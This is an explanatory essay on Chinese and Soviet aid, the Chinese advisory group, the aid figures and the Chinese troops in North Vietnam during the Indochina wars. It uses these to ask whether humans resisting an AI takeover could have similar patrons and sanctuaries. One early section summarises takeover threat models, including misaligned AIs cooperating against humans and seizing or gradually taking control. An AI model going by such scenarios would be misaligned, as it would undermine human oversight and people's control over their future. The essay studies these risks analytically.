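# Soviet and Chinese aid, sanctuaries and the Ho Chi Minh Trail in the Vietnam wars, and whether humans resisting an AI takeover could have anything like them

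## The two Indochina wars and their outside supporters

Vietnamese communists fought two long wars between 1946 and 1975 in Indochina, the French colonial name for what are now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. The first, against France, ended in 1954 and left them holding the northern half of Vietnam. The second, against the United States and the South Vietnamese government it supported, ended with the fall of Saigon on 30 April 1975 and left them holding all of Vietnam. American combat troops did much of the fighting in the second war from 1965 until they left in 1973. Both opponents were richer than the communists and had far more aircraft. In both wars, China and the Soviet Union sent the communists arms, and communist forces could move and rest in Laos and Cambodia.

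### The map

Vietnam runs along the eastern edge of mainland South-East Asia, broad in the north and south and narrow in the middle. China lies across its northern border, where the provinces of Yunnan and Guangxi meet the Vietnamese highlands. Hanoi, the northern capital, is inland in the Red River delta, about a hundred kilometres west of Haiphong, the north's main port. Foreign goods could reach Hanoi by ship through Haiphong or overland from China.

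Vietnam borders Laos and Cambodia to the west. Laos, mountainous and landlocked, runs beside Vietnam from the Chinese border to south of Vietnam's narrow middle. Cambodia lies south of Laos and shares the rest of the border, which comes within about fifty kilometres of Saigon, the southern capital.

From 1954 a ceasefire line near the 17th parallel divided Vietnam. It ran only 76 kilometres from the sea to Laos, so soldiers could watch it. South Vietnam's border with Laos and Cambodia was many times longer. A North Vietnamese soldier could walk west into Laos, then south, then east into South Vietnam without crossing the ceasefire line.

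### The French war, 1946–1954

France had ruled Indochina since the nineteenth century, and Japan occupied it during the Second World War. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the communist leader Ho Chi Minh declared an independent Democratic Republic of Vietnam (DRV). France tried to retake its colony, and by December 1946 it was at war with Ho's movement, the Viet Minh.

The Viet Minh fought for three years without the support of a major power. No state recognised the DRV until 18 January 1950, when the People's Republic of China, itself only a few months old, did so. Later that month, according to *China and the French Indochina War* (2024), Ho arrived at the Chinese border to seek aid, and he told his hosts in Beijing that he had walked barefoot for seventeen days on the way. Stalin was mainly concerned with Europe and doubted what the Vietnamese could do, so he left the matter to the Chinese.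 That autumn the Viet Minh broke the French hold on the border, and from then on they had direct access to China.

France also had an outside supporter, the United States, so foreign help alone cannot explain who won. *Dien Bien Phu & the Fall of French Indochina, 1954*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, notes that France struggled in Indochina despite American financial assistance. A photograph in an Air Force chronology from the US Department of Defense shows American C-119 transport planes, on loan to the French, taking off from an airfield near Haiphong in spring 1954.

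The Viet Minh did badly in open country. Between December 1950 and June 1951 their commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, attacked the Red River delta three times, lost heavily to French artillery and abandoned the offensive. They did better in the mountains of the north-west, next to Laos and far from the main French bases. In November 1953 the French commander, Henri Navarre, dropped six parachute battalions into a valley there, Dien Bien Phu, hoping to block the way into Laos. The Viet Minh surrounded the valley, hauled guns over the mountains and cut the air supply. The garrison surrendered on 7 May 1954.

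The Viet Minh won at Dien Bien Phu but had more men killed in the battle than the French. *Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, on the French government's remembrance website Chemins de mémoire, lists 1,700 French dead and 1,600 missing, against at least 8,000 Viet Minh lost and more than 15,000 wounded. The Viet Minh took 10,300 prisoners, of whom only 3,300 came home. Western historians estimate that 175,000 to 300,000 Viet Minh were killed or went missing over the whole war. The French side lost about 133,000, including some 59,000 from the army of the Vietnamese state that France had set up.

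The French side still had the larger force in Indochina after Dien Bien Phu. Early in July 1954 Giap told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the enemy had around 470,000 troops there to his own 300,000 or so, and still held the big cities. Zhou asked how long it would take to seize all of Indochina if France sent more men and the Americans stayed out. Giap estimated two to three years, or more likely three to five.

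An international conference in Geneva had taken up the war on 8 May, the day after the garrison surrendered. The DRV's negotiator, Pham Van Dong, asked for control of most of Vietnam. Zhou and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pressed him to take less, because Zhou believed asking too much would bring in the United States. They hoped for a dividing line at the 16th parallel. The new French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, had promised to resign if he had no settlement by 20 July, and he insisted on the 17th parallel. Zhou and Molotov gave way, and the parties reached agreement in the early hours of 21 July.

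Historians disagree about how far Zhou's persuasion moved the Vietnamese leaders. Some historians cited in *China and the French Indochina War* think the leaders had already decided to compromise because they too feared American intervention. Either way, the Soviet Union and China, the DRV's most powerful supporters, preferred a quick peace with a smaller gain, and the DRV settled for half the country.

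### The American war, 1965–1973, and the fall of Saigon

The division was supposed to be temporary, with elections in 1956 to reunite the country. But Ngo Dinh Diem, the anticommunist who led the southern state, refused to hold them. Both he and the United States had declined to endorse the Geneva accords. The DRV broke the provisions meant to keep Laos and Cambodia neutral. By the end of the 1950s a new war had begun in the South.

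English-language writers usually call the Democratic Republic of Vietnam (DRV) after 1954 North Vietnam. Its regular army was the People's Army of Vietnam (PAVN). Americans called the communist-led fighters based in the South the Viet Cong. The United States backed South Vietnam, which had its own army and a government in Saigon, against both forces.

Nalty's official history, *Air War over South Vietnam, 1968–1975* (2000), describes how a war between proxies became a war between principals. At first the United States trained and supplied the South Vietnamese while North Vietnam backed the Viet Cong. Between 1965 and 1968 American troops took over the fighting from the South Vietnamese. In early 1968 the communists launched the Tet offensive, a wave of surprise attacks across the South during the lunar new year holiday. The Viet Cong suffered crippling losses, and PAVN soldiers who had come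 down through Laos likewise took over the fighting from them.

North Vietnam had nothing comparable to American firepower. From 1964 to August 1973 the US Air Force dropped 6.16 million tons of bombs and other ordnance on Indochina, nearly three times the 2.15 million tons it had used in the Second World War. Navy and Marine aircraft dropped another 1.5 million. The bombing of South Vietnam, the country the Americans were defending, came to roughly 500 pounds per inhabitant.

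Tet failed as a military operation, but it came just after official assurances of progress and shook American confidence that force could make Hanoi give up. Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, began handing the ground war back to the South Vietnamese, a policy known as Vietnamization, and used air power to cover the American withdrawal. American troops entered Cambodia in 1970, and South Vietnamese troops with American support attacked the supply route in Laos in 1971. According to Nalty, both operations served mainly to keep the PAVN from disrupting the withdrawal.

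In March 1972 the PAVN invaded the South in a conventional offensive. Its massed troops and long supply lines were far easier to bomb than the tracks through Laos, and American aircraft stopped the offensive. The PAVN still had its foreign support, but it lost to air power once it fought in the open. The 1973 peace agreement nevertheless left PAVN forces on the southern ground they had taken. When the fighting resumed in the spring of 1975, the United States did not intervene, and North Vietnam conquered the South.

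### The outside supporters

A patron is a state (or, in an AI takeover, any power) outside the attacker's control that supplies or protects a resistance for its own reasons. A sanctuary is territory that a force can fight from and withdraw to because its enemy cannot or will not attack there. A supply line is the route and organisation that carry people and goods from a rear area to the fighting.

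North Vietnam's two patrons, China and the Soviet Union, were enemies for most of the American war. They had signed an alliance in 1950, but after Stalin died in 1953, Mao Zedong came to think the new Soviet leaders were too willing to coexist with the West, and they came to think he was reckless. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its technical experts from China, and in 1969 the two armies fought on their common border. Both countries still supplied North Vietnam, because neither wanted to leave the leadership of the communist world, or the credit for helping Hanoi, to the other.

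Vietnamese units fighting the French had a sanctuary in China, where they trained. In the American war, the best-known sanctuaries were the border areas of Cambodia. North Vietnam sent men and goods into the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of paths and roads through Laos and Cambodia that went around the ceasefire line.

### AI takeover, and why Vietnam is a useful comparison

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose aims differ from those of humans, gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if AI systems come to outsmart people and their combined thinking dwarfs humanity's, those whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. How likely this is remains disputed, and *Superintelligence and the Triple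 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that people also disagree about whether the misalignment would be detected before it was too late.

Writers disagree about what losing to AI would look like. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a broader list by Bales of three mechanisms, in which AI systems might actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what is worth having (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts sudden seizures of power with a newer family of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as they hand over decisions.

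The comparison with Vietnam applies where people survive a takeover, know they have an enemy and keep fighting it. It is a poor guide to a slow takeover, in which there may be no recognisable attacker and no moment to start resisting, and no guide at all to one that kills everyone quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans might remain numerous and even prosperous after a takeover, but treats their loss of influence as existential only if they have also permanently lost the means of reversing it. If a resistance could still win, the takeover would not yet be complete.

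Vietnam is relevant because the argument that humans would lose to AI relies heavily on relative strength. Karnofsky considers the objection that many rival AI systems would keep one another in check, and answers that if the AIs are willing to cooperate against humans, what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". As a general rule about war, this would have predicted that France would keep Indochina and the United States would keep South Vietnam. The test is imperfect, because neither country committed anything like its total resources, and an AI seeking control of the whole world might hold nothing back. Still, the weaker side won, and what made that possible bears on whether people could repeat it.

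In some of the historical precedents used in this literature, the side that corresponds to the AI won. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looks at Spanish and Portuguese conquerors who overcame much larger societies with small forces. Kokotajlo warns that he is no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the army quickly overthrew an elected government and ended 46 years of democratic rule. In Vietnam the side that corresponds to the AI lost, so the case can show which conditions a resistance needs and an attacker would want to remove.

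One argument is that we can learn nothing about an AI takeover from human wars. *AI can win a conflict against us* compares people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing people. The chimpanzees would lose even if they united and matched human numbers, because the smarter side can find strategies that the other cannot foresee. The Americans had no such advantage over Giap, who could understand what a bomber was for and work out where the next one would come from. If the gap in intelligence were as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees, we could learn little from Vietnam. We could learn more if AI systems were closer to human ability and had to rely on numbers and resources to win, which Karnofsky thinks possible.

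Which of Hanoi's advantages came from outside, and could humans resisting an AI takeover have them? Many were its own, including a disciplined party and a readiness to take losses for thirty years. Hanoi also benefited when American voters tired of the war, an advantage that no ally supplied and that humans might not have against an AI. Its arms, its refuge over the border and its road through Laos did come from outside, and each depended on there being places the United States did not control.

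## Chinese advisers and supplies for the Viet Minh, 1950–1954

The Viet Minh survived three years of war against France before any patron helped them, but Chinese aid can help explain what they did next. A guerrilla army on its own can ambush, hide and recruit, but it rarely has the ammunition, heavy weapons or trained staff officers to destroy large units and hold the ground afterwards.

At the end of 1949 the Viet Minh had a mixture of weapons. Zasloff (1967) traces the weapons' origins in *The Role of the Sanctuary in Insurgency*, a study for the US Air Force based on French and English sources. The Americans and British had parachuted some in for use against Japan. In 1945 the Japanese handed over 30,000 rifles and 1,000 automatic weapons seized from the French. Chinese Nationalist troops, who occupied the north after the Japanese surrender, sold more before they left in 1946. After that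 the Viet Minh relied mostly on weapons captured from the French, and operated in units no larger than battalions.

Zasloff argues that insurgents need different things at different stages. In 1925, when Ho Chi Minh organised perhaps ten young exiles in Canton, China was useful as a safe place to meet, and howitzers would not have helped. By 1950 the Viet Minh had commanders and plenty of recruits but lacked equipment and training.

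### Ho Chi Minh in Beijing and Moscow

Ho wrote to Mao in August 1949 asking for every kind of aid. The Chinese party responded by sending Luo Guibo, an army commander with long guerrilla experience, to Vietnam as its liaison. In his memoir, *A Glorious Model of Proletarian Internationalism* (1992), Luo says the party decided this after Ho visited Beijing, but according to *China and the French Indochina War*, Luo left on 16 January 1950, two weeks before Ho arrived.

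Mao was in Moscow, so Ho met Mao's deputy, Liu Shaoqi, who advised Mao to grant all of Ho's requests. Ho also wanted Soviet help and took the train to Moscow on 3 February. Stalin agreed to recognise the DRV, but Chinese researchers with access to the archives told the historian Chen Jian, for *China and the First Indo-China War, 1950–54* (1993), that Stalin refused direct military and financial support. That refusal was consistent with his agreement with Liu in the summer of 1949 that China would take the larger part in promoting revolution in East Asia. Mao and Zhou Enlai promised Ho all the help he needed, and he travelled back to China on their train.

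The Chinese leaders helped the Viet Minh because they thought it their mission to spread a revolution modelled on China's, and because they feared a clash with the United States in Korea, the Taiwan Strait or Indochina. Some of the defeated Nationalist troops had also fled to the Vietnamese border. Helping the Vietnamese seemed more urgent once the Korean War broke out on 25 June 1950. Two days later Liu told the officers bound for Vietnam that China too would be in difficulty if the enemy stayed there.

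### The Chinese Military Advisory Group

These officers became the Chinese Military Advisory Group, which Beijing formally set up in late July 1950 with 79 experienced commanders under General Wei Guoqing. Mao told them to help the Vietnamese build a regular army and plan and run major operations. The group reached Vietnam in August and finished its work in July 1954. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Once Upon a Proxy War* says about 450 Chinese soldiers deployed with the group, a figure that probably includes support staff. The writer Bernard Fall claimed that 20,000 to 30,000 Chinese volunteers fought in Viet Minh ranks, but Zasloff thinks this is a great exaggeration and points out that the French never captured a Chinese soldier.

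Nguyen's *Chinese military advisors in Vietnam in the early 1950s* describes how the group worked. The advisers visited the front, drafted proposals and cabled them to Beijing. They took the reply, usually from Mao or Deng Xiaoping, to Giap and Ho, and sometimes to Ho alone. Beijing's instructions also required the Vietnamese party's Central Committee to approve the general plan. The Vietnamese could therefore refuse in principle, but refusing Mao cannot have been easy when their army depended on Chinese ammunition.

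Many Vietnamese soldiers trained in China. A French intelligence officer told Zasloff that up to 18 battalions had crossed the border for training and equipment before October 1950, and by the ceasefire the reported total was about 40,000 men. The CIA's *Chinese Communist and Soviet Military Aid to the Viet Minh* (1951), an unverified intelligence report, describes a group of 1,200 who finished a course at Fangcheng, in southern China, in late November 1950 and left as a regiment with 15 mortars, 36 machine guns and 700 rifles. Regiment 9, one of the best Viet Minh units, had two mortars in 1948 and 24 three years later.

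The whole army changed in the same way. George Tanham, an American analyst who used French army records, counted 32 regular Viet Minh battalions and 137 regional ones in April 1949, and 117 regular and 37 regional by June 1951. The total fell slightly, from 169 to 154, while local units became regular ones that could move and fight together. The Viet Minh did some of this themselves, having begun to reorganise before the Chinese came, but they could not have equipped so many regular battalions from captured stocks.

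### The border campaign, September–October 1950

Ho and Liu had already discussed opening the frontier, which the French held with a line of forts. In July 1950 Beijing sent General Chen Geng, one of its ablest commanders, to help plan the attack. The Vietnamese had intended to attack both Lao Cai and Cao Bang but dropped Lao Cai because they lacked grain. Chen advised them to begin with smaller posts instead of storming Cao Bang, so that they would gain experience and confidence, and to ambush the reinforcements that the French would send up from Lang Son. Chinese officers joined Vietnamese headquarters down to battalion level to help carry out the plan.

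The campaign began on 16 September. After 48 hours of fighting, the Viet Minh took Dong Khe, a post on the road that joined Cao Bang to the rest of Vietnam. The French then sent five battalions against the DRV's capital at Thai Nguyen, but Chen Geng insisted on keeping up the pressure on Cao Bang. By mid-October the French had given up the border line. According to Chinese party figures, the French lost nearly 3,000 men, while Zasloff puts their losses at 6,000.

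Chinese help was plainly important here. Between April and September 1950 China delivered more than 14,000 guns, 1,700 machine guns, about 150 cannon and 2,800 tons of grain, along with ammunition, medicine and radios. But the Viet Minh also captured a good deal from the French. By Fall's count, they took more than 8,000 rifles, 1,200 submachine guns, 940 machine guns and 450 trucks in the campaign. In about a month they captured well over half as many small arms as China had given them in six. The French had also half expected to lose the frontier. General Revers, their army chief of staff, had recommended in 1949 that they withdraw the garrisons if Chinese communist troops reached the border, and the Viet Minh had obtained his confidential report.

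The Viet Minh now also had a vast rear area in China, which they could not have captured from the French. China built roads and extended its railway from Nanning towards the frontier. The French lacked the aircraft to bomb southern China, even if they had dared to, and they managed only scattered air raids on the supply routes inside Vietnam.

### Defeats in the delta and a refusal of troops

After the border victory Giap boasted that he would have Ho back in Hanoi by the end of 1950. He had discussed the plan for his three failed offensives in the Red River delta with the Chinese advisers, and Beijing had endorsed it. Chen Jian notes in *China and the First Indo-China War, 1950–54* that Chinese sources on the war cover these setbacks in far less detail than the victories before and after them. Chinese advice was evidently good in the mountains, where the Viet Minh could isolate French posts,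 but in open country it was no better than Giap's own judgement.

In November 1951 the French took Hoa Binh, a town on the Viet Minh's main route between north and south. Luo proposed attacking the town and sending other units into the delta behind French lines. Giap lost heavily in assaults on the French positions and had to withdraw. The raids in the delta then drew French troops away, and the French abandoned Hoa Binh.

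Luo next recommended fighting in the north-west. While planning that campaign in 1952, Vietnamese leaders asked through the advisers whether China might send "volunteers", as it called its army in Korea. On 22 July China's military leadership flatly refused. It cited a principle that Chinese troops should not operate across the border, although hundreds of thousands of them were then fighting in Korea. China's losses there were probably closer to the real reason. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev remembered Zhou telling him before the Geneva Conference, "We've already lost too many men in Korea".

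Zasloff, writing before the 1952 request became known, thought the Viet Minh wanted supplies and would have accepted large numbers of Chinese soldiers only if the Americans intervened. He reasoned that Chinese troops would have ruined the movement's standing as a nationalist cause. The request shows that the movement's leaders were sometimes willing to take that risk. Zasloff also reports that a Viet Minh official who defected in 1952 claimed China had agreed to intervene if the Viet Minh faced decisive defeat, but that situation never arose.

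Instead of sending soldiers, Beijing advised the Viet Minh to concentrate their forces and take the easiest targets first, beginning with the town of Nghia Lo. Eight Vietnamese regiments attacked on 14 October and overran most of the French posts around the town within ten days. By early December the Viet Minh held large parts of the north-west.

In August 1953 the Vietnamese Politburo, on Giap's initiative, decided to return to the delta. Beijing sent two telegrams in three days urging it to stay in the north-west. Ho agreed with Beijing, and after much debate the Politburo reversed its decision. The Viet Minh then advanced, and Navarre responded by dropping his parachutists into Dien Bien Phu. The advice to stay in the north-west was probably the most important the Chinese gave, because it kept Giap from repeating his worst defeat.

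### How much China sent

*Aid, Chinese Communist*, an entry in the Université du Québec à Montréal's Indochina War dictionary, gives annual totals from Vietnamese sources that add up to about 21,500 tons of aid between May 1950 and June 1954. Tanham's monthly estimates from French army records look very different.

| Period | Vietnamese total (tons) | Vietnamese average per month | Tanham's estimate per month |
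|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 1950 | 3,983 | 498 | none given |
| 1951 | 6,086 | 507 | 10–20 |
| 1952 | 2,160 | 180 | 250 (late in the year) |
| 1953 | 4,400 | 367 | 400–600 |
| January–June 1954 | 4,892 | 815 | 1,500 (start of the siege) to 4,000 (June) |

The two series are fairly close in 1952 and 1953, but in 1951 the Vietnamese figure is at least 25 times Tanham's, and in 1954 it is far below his.

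Food could account for much of the difference in 1951. The Vietnamese totals include rice, while Tanham describes Chinese aid as three-quarters fuel and ammunition and the rest arms, medical supplies and signal equipment, and does not mention food. The 2,800 tons of grain that China sent in spring and summer 1950 would make up about 70 per cent of the Vietnamese total for that year. French intelligence officers watching for weapons may not have counted it.

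Food makes the 1954 gap harder to explain, because the Vietnamese total includes it and is still smaller. Dates explain part of the gap. The garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered on 7 May, so the 4,000 tons that Tanham gives for June had no bearing on the battle, and the fair comparison is between the Vietnamese average of 815 tons a month and Tanham's 1,500. The June figure also cannot fit the Vietnamese records, because it would leave only 892 tons for the previous five months.

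UQAM adds that between July and September 1954, after the fighting had stopped in the north, the DRV received another 11,546 tons, about 3,850 a month, that China and the Soviet Union had already budgeted. French analysts may have seen this shipment building up near the border in June and counted it as delivered, though this is a guess.

Both sides also had reasons to distort their figures. French intelligence officers told Zasloff that their commanders liked to attribute the Viet Minh's growth to Chinese supplies and played down the weapons that French and allied troops lost or sold. The Viet Minh wanted to look self-reliant, so they had reason to understate Chinese aid.

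A Chinese list of deliveries for the siege provides a rough check. According to *China and the French Indochina War*, China sent more than 200 trucks, more than 10,000 barrels of oil, over 100 cannon, 3,000 guns, about 2.4 million bullets, over 60,000 artillery shells and some 1,700 tons of grain. If a barrel weighs about 150 kilograms, an average shell 15 kilograms and a truck 3.5 tons, the total is between 4,000 and 5,000 tons, depending on whether the trucks are counted. That is close to the Vietnamese figure of 4,892 tons for the half-year. The weights are approximate and the periods do not match exactly. But Chinese authors published their figures after the two countries had fallen out, when they had good reason to make the aid look large, so the Vietnamese record is probably nearer the truth than 1,500 tons a month.

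Either way, the quantity was small. A French general put American aid to the French side at 10,000 tons a month in 1953, about 27 times the monthly average of Chinese aid that year according to Vietnamese figures. The Viet Minh also did not do better in the years when they received more aid. They received the most in 1951, when they lost in the delta, and the least in 1952, when they took much of the north-west.

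### Chinese guns and training at Dien Bien Phu

One of Zasloff's French informants estimated that Chinese goods never exceeded 20 per cent of the Viet Minh's total supplies. Vietnamese peasants grew and carried most of the rest. But farming could not supply shells, and at Dien Bien Phu China provided most of the ammunition and the key weapons.

French gunners had expected little danger from Viet Minh artillery because guns normally fire from behind a hill, and shells fired from behind the hills around Dien Bien Phu would have passed over the French positions in the basin. The Viet Minh instead dug their 105 mm howitzers into the slopes facing the French and fired straight at them, as the Chinese had done in Korea. The writer Jules Roy counted 24 of these howitzers. A French intelligence officer counted 12, of which China had supplied eight and the Viet Minh had captured four. Most of the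 "over 100 cannon" on the Chinese list must therefore have been other types.

Training in China mattered most in the fight against French aircraft. The garrison depended on supplies landed or dropped by plane, and China sent back four Vietnamese anti-aircraft battalions that had been training there. By mid-April the French had lost their air link and held less than two square kilometres. When an attack on the centre stalled at the end of March, China summoned engineers from its army in Korea to advise on trenches and tunnels. Two more Chinese-trained battalions, with recoilless guns and multiple rocket launchers, arrived just before the final assault. Their rockets helped destroy the last defences, but the garrison was already close to collapse.

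American and French officials claimed more than this. In April 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told Congress of reports that Chinese soldiers were manning anti-aircraft guns and driving 1,000 supply trucks. A senior French intelligence officer later told Zasloff that his office had found no hard evidence for such numbers. He suspected someone else in French intelligence had produced them for the Americans, who were then considering air strikes to save the garrison.

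### Who deserves the credit

Ho often denied receiving Chinese aid, and as late as 1966 neither Beijing nor Hanoi had admitted it. Secrecy was useful because open Chinese involvement would have made American intervention easier to justify. President Eisenhower later wrote of having had "no incontrovertible evidence of overt Red Chinese participation". The dispute became public after the two governments had become enemies, and in 1979 they fought a border war.

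Chinese writers say that Chinese officers largely directed the war. In his diary, Chen Geng called Giap "slippery and not very upright and honest". Other advisers recalled that Ho usually accepted their suggestions and made peace between them and Giap. The Independent's *Chinese claim* (1993) reports that an article in the *China Daily* credited Wei Guoqing with the idea for the mass attack at Dien Bien Phu.

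Nguyen finds that about ten of the 1,360 pages in Giap's memoir mention the Chinese advisers. Giap blamed them for "human wave" assaults, in which massed infantry charges a defended position. He wrote that he lost far too many men when he followed this advice, and that he later stopped listening. Chen Jian found no Chinese source that mentions or denies the advice. If the *China Daily* meant the same tactics, it credited Wei with something Giap considered a Chinese mistake.

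Giap's strongest evidence that he made his own decisions comes from January 1954. He had ordered the attack on Dien Bien Phu for the 25th, but Ho had told him to strike only if he was certain to win, and he called it off. Nguyen believes Giap didn't seek permission from the Chinese or his own Politburo because there was no time. The attack began seven weeks later. If this account is right, the Vietnamese commander could cancel a plan already in motion, even for the war's decisive battle. But Chinese accounts describe the advisers correcting Giap's mistakes in the battle, and the dispute can't be settled without the orders and telegrams from both sides.

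Historians disagree about whether the Viet Minh could have won alone. According to Ross's (2020) review, Xiaobing Li's *Building Hồ's Army* presents Chinese support as "crucial and indispensable" in both Indochina wars. Nguyen warns that Chinese scholars who reach this conclusion have used only Chinese sources, and cites the historian William Duiker, who thought it misleading to suggest that the Viet Minh could not have won without outside help.

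Zasloff thinks the question can't be answered, partly because Chinese aid also strengthened the French side. The United States had pressed the Dutch to leave Indonesia in 1949, and it might have treated France the same way if the Viet Minh had not been allied with communist China. Instead it paid for the French war, and by 1954 it was covering the whole cost. Without China, the Viet Minh would have had fewer guns, but France might also have had much less money to fight them.

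## Chinese troops in North Vietnam and Laos

China refused to send soldiers to help the Viet Minh in 1952, but it sent them to North Vietnam in 1965. By China's count, about 320,000 served there. They built roads, repaired railways and fired anti-aircraft guns, mostly north of Hanoi, while PAVN soldiers went south. Almost none of the Chinese troops fought on the ground.

In substitution, a patron's people do work in the resistance's home territory, which frees the resistance's own people to fight. In combat intervention, the patron's people fight the enemy themselves, as the Chinese had done in Korea. Substitution usually leads to fewer deaths among the patron's people and less risk of open war. The same soldier can do both, and many of the Chinese troops in North Vietnam did.

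### Le Duan's request, April 1965

According to a Chinese source cited by Zhai (2014) in *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964-1965*, China and North Vietnam agreed in 1963, before the American bombing began, that Chinese combat troops would enter North Vietnam if American soldiers crossed the 17th parallel. The Chinese troops would fight in the North so that the PAVN could march south. The date and details of this agreement remain unclear.

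Mao became less eager to send troops as war came closer. Xiao and Zhang's *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75* describes him criticising his generals in August 1964 for being too anxious to do so. He then asked the Vietnamese how Chinese units would operate in their country and overcome the language barrier, and got no clear answer. In January 1965 he admitted to the American journalist Edgar Snow that his earlier remarks about sending troops had been "empty talk".

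In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, its sustained bombing of North Vietnam, and landed marines in the South. Early in April Le Duan, the head of the Vietnamese party, went to Beijing with Giap and asked for volunteer pilots and soldiers, and for engineers to work on roads, railways and bridges. Liu Shaoqi promised to send any troops Hanoi requested, but only those.

In May Ho Chi Minh asked Mao for help with twelve roads north of Hanoi, and a treaty signed on the 30th committed China to build 1,785 kilometres of highway by the end of 1966. Zhou Enlai told his generals that American attacks had cut the supplies reaching the South, and that Hanoi was sending troops to build roads there and in Laos. "Therefore they need our support to construct roads in the North," he said. So the Chinese first freed Vietnamese road-builders to work on roads elsewhere, and the fighting benefited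 later.

In June the two armies' chiefs of staff agreed on when China would do more. As long as the war stayed as it was, North Vietnam would do the fighting itself, with Chinese support. China would send air and naval forces if the Americans used theirs to back a South Vietnamese attack on the North, and would send its army if American ground troops invaded the North.

China never sent the pilots Hanoi had asked for. According to a Vietnamese White Paper of 1979, the Chinese General Staff wrote on 16 July 1965 that "the time was not appropriate". Vietnam was collecting grievances against China that year, when the two countries fought a border war, but Zhai accepts that the pilots never came. He suggests that China's air force was too limited and that Beijing feared a direct clash with the United States. Of everything Le Duan requested, pilots would have done the least to free North Vietnamese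 for other duties, because North Vietnam had only begun to train its own jet pilots.

### Engineers and gunners

The first units arrived in June 1965. Engineers built new roads and repaired roads, bridges and airfields damaged in American raids. Railway troops worked on the lines, and other units handled supplies and cleared mines. The roads and railways in the northern provinces carried goods from China, so this work helped keep open North Vietnam's land link with its patrons.

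Chinese anti-aircraft divisions defended some of the same places. According to the blog CherriesWriter (2026), their guns were in the border region, at the Yen Bai rail junction and around the Thai Nguyen steelworks, and made up about 35 per cent of North Vietnam's anti-aircraft defences. China replaced each unit after six months so that as many gunners as possible gained combat experience, which means it was using the war to train its own army.

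China insisted that its people not work near the Demilitarized Zone, the strip along the ceasefire line, where they might have met American troops, but they still came under air attack. Zhai counts 1,100 dead and 4,200 wounded. On HistoryNet, the US Army historian Erik Villard gives almost the same numbers and attributes the casualties to American air strikes. About one in 290 of the Chinese who served died, a low rate for troops who spent months under bombing.

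Le Duan once thanked the Chinese by saying that their small losses might have saved two or three million Vietnamese lives. That would be more than a tenth of North Vietnam's population, which was under 20 million. He was being polite to a patron rather than making an estimate.

### How many Chinese came

Chinese sources agree on a total of about 320,000 Chinese troops. Xiao and Zhang take their figure from a Chinese military history published in 1989, and add that as many as 170,000 were there at one time. Villard's breakdown raises a doubt about this peak. He counts 150,000 gunners in 16 divisions and 170,000 troops in engineer units, which add up to exactly 320,000. The same 170,000 is therefore the peak for all Chinese troops in one account and the total number of engineers in the other.

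The length of the gunners' tours also makes the peak look high. If 150,000 gunners served six months each between August 1965 and March 1969, an average of about 21,000 were in the country at once. For the peak to reach 170,000, nearly 150,000 of the 170,000 engineers would have had to be there at the same time. That could have happened if most engineers came early and stayed for years, or somebody may have copied a total into the wrong column. CherriesWriter reports 181,000 Chinese soldiers deployed by 1967 but does not make clear whether they were all there together.

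Estimates from outside China are much lower. Allen Whiting, an American scholar who had access to intelligence reports, put the number of Chinese troops at 50,000, and Vietnamese sources told him it was 20,000. Some of the gap may come from comparing the number present at one time with the total who served, which was far larger because troops rotated every six months. American intelligence could also have missed units.

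Chinese historians had reason to give high troop numbers, and Vietnamese officials low ones, as with the aid against the French. Whiting had less at stake than either, and later Chinese publications broadly confirmed his description of what the troops did. The number present in a typical month was probably closer to his figure than to 170,000.

### How many Vietnamese they freed

Xiao and Zhang write that the Chinese force let Hanoi free "a large number of its own men" for the South, but they do not say how many. A rough calculation multiplies three things:

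soldiers freed = Chinese present × share of their work that Vietnamese would otherwise have done × share of those Vietnamese whom the army could have sent south

Setting both shares at 100 per cent, as if every Chinese soldier released one Vietnamese soldier, is too generous, because some of the Chinese fed, supplied and treated the rest, and some built roads that Hanoi might have managed without. A reasonable guess is that Vietnamese would otherwise have done three-quarters of the work. Many of them would have been women or older men, whom the army would not have sent to the front, so the guess for the second share is a half. The table compares the results with a round figure of 300,000 for the PAVN in 1964.

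| Source of the estimate | Chinese troops | Freed, one for one | Share of the PAVN | Freed, with both deductions | Share of the PAVN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese peak | 170,000 | 170,000 | 57% | 64,000 | 21% |
| Whiting | 50,000 | 50,000 | 17% | 19,000 | 6% |
| Vietnamese sources | 20,000 | 20,000 | 7% | 7,500 | 2.5% |

The answer depends more on which count of Chinese troops is right than on the two guesses. On the Chinese peak figure, Hanoi gained the equivalent of a fifth of its 1964 army even after the deductions, compared with less than one large division on the Vietnamese figure. Whiting's figure and the Vietnamese one may also be totals of everyone who came over the years, in which case the last two rows are too high.

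Some of the simplifications have the opposite effect. Chinese engineers may have had machinery and training that the Vietnamese lacked, so replacing each one would have taken several labourers. If Hanoi could not have replaced them at all, the Chinese freed no Vietnamese to fight, but they kept trains and lorries moving that would otherwise have stopped, so North Vietnam gained supplies instead of soldiers.

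Taking over a soldier's work also frees him only once. If a Vietnamese engineer went south and was killed, the Chinese engineer who had taken his place could not free another. Xiao and Zhang put communist losses in two months of the Tet offensive at about 32,000 dead and 5,800 captured. On the highest count with deductions, the Chinese presence would have replaced less than twice that number. It was a large one-time addition to the army, but Hanoi still had to replace later losses from its own population.

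### Gunners as combatants

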